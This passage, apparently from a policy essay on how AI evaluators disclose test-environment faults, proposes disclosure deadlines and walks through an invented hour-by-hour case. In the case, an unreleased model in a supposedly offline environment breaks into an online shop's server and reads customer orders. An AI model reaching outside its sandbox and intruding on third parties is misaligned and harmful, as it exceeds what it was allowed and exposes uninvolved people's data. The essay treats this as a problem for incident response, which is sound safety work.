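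A much shorter version of the deadline is still worth adopting. An evaluator could promise to announce a fault and the number of labs affected 14 days after first warning its clients, without naming any clients. Each lab could speak earlier about its own model. Irregular warned its clients in late July, so under this rule the public would have learned by mid-August that four labs were involved. Instead, Google's case stayed secret until 18 September.

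AISI and OpenAI coordinated in a simpler way by publishing their accounts on the same day, 4 August, so readers could compare them immediately. But a shared publication date shouldn't delay private warnings, and OpenAI had heard from AISI only the day before.

### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose an evaluator has tested models for Labs A, B and C in the same environment, which everyone believed was offline. The evaluator's contracts resemble OpenAI's published terms, so it needs written permission to share an unreleased model's output. An engineer then notices a test machine connecting to a real web address.

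| Time | What the evaluator does | What the other party hears |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Sees the connection | |
| 09:20 | Stops every run in the environment, including one for Lab A, and saves a copy of the machines | |
| 09:50 | Finds from its records that all three labs have used the environment since 2 March | |
| 10:00 | Sends the same message to each lab's emergency contact | The environment may have been online since 2 March. Stop using it and keep your transcripts. More news by 16:00 |
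| 10:40 | Finds that Lab B's unreleased model entered an online shop's server last Thursday and read customer orders | |
| 10:50 | Phones Lab B | What the model did and to whom. The evaluator will phone the shop at noon and wants permission to send extracts from the transcript |
| 12:00 | Phones the shop, then writes | When the break-in happened, the address it came from, the password the intruder used, which orders it read, and that the run has ended |
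| 14:00 | Receives Lab B's permission and sends the extracts | The shop can see each step, with the model's name removed |
| 15:00 | Briefs the national cyber agency and the government AI institute, together with Lab B | The fault, the break-in, and that other labs used the environment |
| 16:00 | Phones Labs A and C separately | What the evaluator has found so far in that lab's own runs |
| 17:00 | Proposes a publication date to the labs and the shop | The evaluator will describe the fault in 14 days and name nobody |

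The evaluator sends the 10:00 message before learning about the shop. A message sent at 10:40 would have been fuller, but Lab C might have started another test in the meantime. Labs A and C never learn the shop's name or which lab's model broke in, but they can check their own runs by searching their transcripts for any outside address.

At 10:50, Lab B's lawyer asks the evaluator to wait until Wednesday, because the model is secret until its launch next week. The evaluator is contractually bound to keep the model's output confidential, but it also ought to warn the shop, whose password still works. It can get the times and network addresses from its own logs, but the password appears only in the transcript.

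The evaluator should give the shop the password at noon, with or without permission. This reveals almost nothing about the model, and Lab B would struggle to justify to a judge leaving the shop exposed for another day. The evaluator should tell Lab B in advance exactly what it will say, and hold back the rest of the transcript until Lab B agrees. The evaluator takes some legal risk, which standing permission in the contract would have removed.

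Lab B gets 70 minutes' notice so it can correct a mistake, for example if the shop had agreed to be part of the test, but it doesn't get a veto. Any deadline Lab B has for reporting to the authorities should run from the 10:50 call, even if its lawyers are still arguing about the transcript.

A second conflict could arise on Wednesday if the shop asks everyone to stay silent for six weeks while it replaces its software, because other organisations need to hear about the fault sooner. The evaluator can keep to its date and leave out anything that would identify the shop or show how the model got in.

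If the review of their runs finds nothing, Labs A and C can resume once a new environment has passed a test showing that it can't reach the internet. Before resuming, Lab B should also find out why its model read a third party's customer orders, because closing the connection doesn't change how the model will behave the next time it finds one open.
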